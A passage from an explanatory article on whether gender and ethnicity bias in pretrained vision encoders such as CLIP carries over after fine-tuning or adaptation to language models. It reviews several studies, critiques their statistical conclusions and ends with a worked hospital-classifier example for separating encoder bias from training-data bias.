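If the rate is 66% for women and 54% for men, the shares are 0.55 and 0.45, and $D$ is 0.005. Swapping the two rates gives the same $D$, so the measure doesn't show which group the model favours.

The researchers then grouped photographs with similar embeddings into clusters and ranked the models again within each cluster. For watermarked pictures, the ranking by gender bias resembled the overall ranking ($\rho=0.59$). For pictures of music, walking, sports and guitars, $\rho$ was 0.29, 0.16, −0.01 and −0.12, and none of these correlations was significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars.

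Some of this inconsistency may be noise, because a cluster needed only 100 images to qualify. With 50 pictures of women and a true rate of 60%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Even so, a practitioner can't assume that an encoder with little bias on a general image collection will also have little bias on hospital photographs.

### Ten encoders connected to the same language model

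For the adaptation test, the researchers chose ten of the CLIP models with similar general accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the language model Phi-3 and trained only a small network between the two, using the same data and settings for all ten. They measured bias in the resulting captions and answers to questions about pictures, both as unequal performance across groups and as a tendency to link groups with particular words.

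None of the 28 correlations between bias before and after adaptation was significant. The strongest was 0.61 ($p=0.06$), between ethnicity bias before adaptation and skin-tone bias after it. When an encoder performed better on lighter-skinned people, the system adapted from it didn't reliably do the same. *From Global to Local* concludes that pretraining bias is "largely irrelevant to downstream bias".

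The data don't support so strong a conclusion. With ten models, $\rho$ has to exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so the study would often miss a moderate relationship. A correlation across models also can't detect a bias that they all share. If all ten encoders linked women with nursing equally strongly and passed that link on in full to later tasks, they would be the source of the bias, but there would be no differences between them to correlate.

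Performance gaps between groups may also be a poor measure of bias in a model's output. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) found that the difference in caption quality between pictures of men and pictures of women stayed near zero even when gender bias in the captions changed markedly.

*From Global to Local* attributes its result to training, which adapts every encoder's output to the same language model and so makes the outputs more alike. To test this, the researchers listed the cosine similarities between all pairs of pictures in each model, then calculated the cosine similarity between different models' lists. The average similarity between lists rose from 0.940 for the original encoders to 0.994 after adaptation.

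This could happen without convergence. Suppose the similarities between pictures average 0.80 in each of two models, with a standard deviation of 0.06, but the two lists of similarities are uncorrelated. The cosine similarity between the lists would still be $0.64/(0.64+0.0036)$, or 0.994, because both consist of similar positive numbers. Subtracting each list's average first would show whether the models arrange the pictures in the same way.

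### When fine-tuning preserves a bias

Experiments that deliberately change the pretrained model give clearer evidence. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain with a simple classifier why a bias can survive. If the classifier has weights $w$ and receives an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ (0 or 1), training changes $w$ in proportion to

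$$\big(\sigma(w\cdot x)-y\big)\,x$$

where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Each change is a multiple of $x$, so training leaves the weights untouched in any direction that none of the new images contain. Fine-tuning only on pictures of women, for example, may leave a bias about men in place.

Researchers trained a model to classify faces as old or young, using celebrity portraits in which most of the men were old and most of the women were young. They then froze all but its last layer and retrained that layer on equal numbers of old and young women. The model still tended to classify men as old, and adding equal numbers of old and young men to the retraining data didn't remove this bias.

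Whether a bias persists can depend on how much of the model is frozen during fine-tuning. In another experiment, Salman and colleagues planted an artificial bias by adding a yellow square to some pictures of dogs. Fine-tuning on balanced data removed this bias when all layers could change, but not when only the last one could. Adapting a language model through prompts alone, which doesn't change its weights, also closely preserves gender bias, with correlations of at least 0.94 in *Bias after Prompting* (2025).

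In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pretrained one network to classify gender and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network on 1,024 portraits to recognise another attribute. The network pretrained on gender had a larger difference in false positives between women and men than the others for only 4 of the 11 attributes tested. The extra bias disappeared with about 512 fine-tuning images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

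A small change in the fine-tuning data also had a large effect. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and a network pretrained with a contrastive method had a false positive difference of −0.46. Raising the women's share in the fine-tuning data to 30% reduced the difference to −0.27 and left the AUC at 0.88. At 40%, the difference was −0.05 and the AUC was 0.85. By contrast, Steed and colleagues found that simple changes to co-occurrence in the fine-tuning data didn't reduce bias in pretrained language models.

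### Similarities before and after fine-tuning

Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, compared the embeddings of six ordinary pretrained models before and after fine-tuning. For each object, they calculated how similar pictures of it alone were to pictures of it with a man or with a woman. Their Bias Transfer Score is Spearman's $\rho$ between these similarities before and after. The last two columns show how strongly the embeddings associate men with cars and women with fashion, before and after fine-tuning on Open Images:

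| Model | Transfer score, COCO | Transfer score, Open Images | Association before | Association after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| ResNet50 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| BiT | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| CLIP | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| SimCLR | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| MoCo | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The transfer score was lower with Open Images than with COCO in five of the six models. Ranjit and colleagues suggest that a larger fine-tuning dataset overwrites more of the original bias. But they also used different test pictures for the two datasets, so size may not be the reason. Judging from the p-values, each score was calculated from only nine pairs of picture sets for COCO and twelve for Open Images.

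Bias can also change during fine-tuning even when the transfer score is high. BiT, a model pretrained on a large labelled dataset, kept most of its ranking, but its association of men with cars and women with fashion nearly doubled. The association grew in four models and clearly weakened only in CLIP. Someone who measured only the final embeddings could therefore blame the encoder for a bias that fine-tuning had strengthened.

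### Gender-neutral pretraining

Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, tried to remove gender bias before fine-tuning. They pretrained LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP further, gradually replacing gendered captions such as "A woman walking her dog" with neutral ones such as "A person walking their dog". They also trained comparison models on the original captions for just as long.

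Cabello and colleagues measured intrinsic bias in LXMERT and ALBEF by hiding gendered words in captions and comparing the models' guesses with the training data. They measured extrinsic bias after fine-tuning the models to answer questions about pictures. Training on gender-neutral captions had no consistent effect on extrinsic bias, which rose or fell depending on the model, task and gender. They conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic bias are independent.

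This is a weak test of independence, because it isn't clear that the neutral captions reduced the intrinsic bias. On the paper's measure, zero means a model reproduces the bias in its data, and a negative value means it has less bias than its data. One LXMERT model went from −0.036 to almost zero, so it went from weakening the bias to reproducing it. The average can also hide opposite changes for different words. Most results come from single training runs.

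Neutral pretraining did help reduce differences in accuracy between gender groups. In an LXMERT model, the gap between the best and worst of the male, female and neutral groups shrank by 4.5 percentage points on one question-answering benchmark, but grew by 0.4 points on another. In image search, all the models still returned about twice as many pictures of men as of women for neutral captions. Part of this imbalance comes from the image collection, which has 345 pictures labelled male and 207 labelled female.

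### What to measure before blaming the encoder

Suppose a hospital's photo classifier, trained on top of CLIP, labels more female doctors than male doctors as nurses. The developer should first measure this gap in the finished system, using hospital photographs in which women and men wear similar clothes. The developer can then compute $G$ from the same photographs and the words "nurse" and "doctor" to check whether the encoder has a matching association. A general benchmark can't replace these tests, because bias can differ greatly between kinds of picture.

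The developer should examine the adaptation data separately, counting how often women and men appear with each label and checking whether wards or scrubs appear more often with women. Even a perfect match between $G$ and the final gap wouldn't show that the encoder caused the gap, because the classifier could have learned the same stereotype from the adaptation data.

To separate the effects of the encoder and the training data, the developer can train the classifier four times, pairing the original or a less biased encoder with the original or balanced data. Suppose the gap is 20 percentage points with the original encoder and data. Balancing the data alone lowers it to 12, changing the encoder alone lowers it to 15, and doing both lowers it to 5. The data account for 8 to 10 points and the encoder for 5 to 7, depending on which the developer changes first. The remaining 5 points come from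 bias that neither change removed.

The less biased encoder should be a modified version of the original, and a randomly modified version should serve as a control. Each combination needs several training runs.
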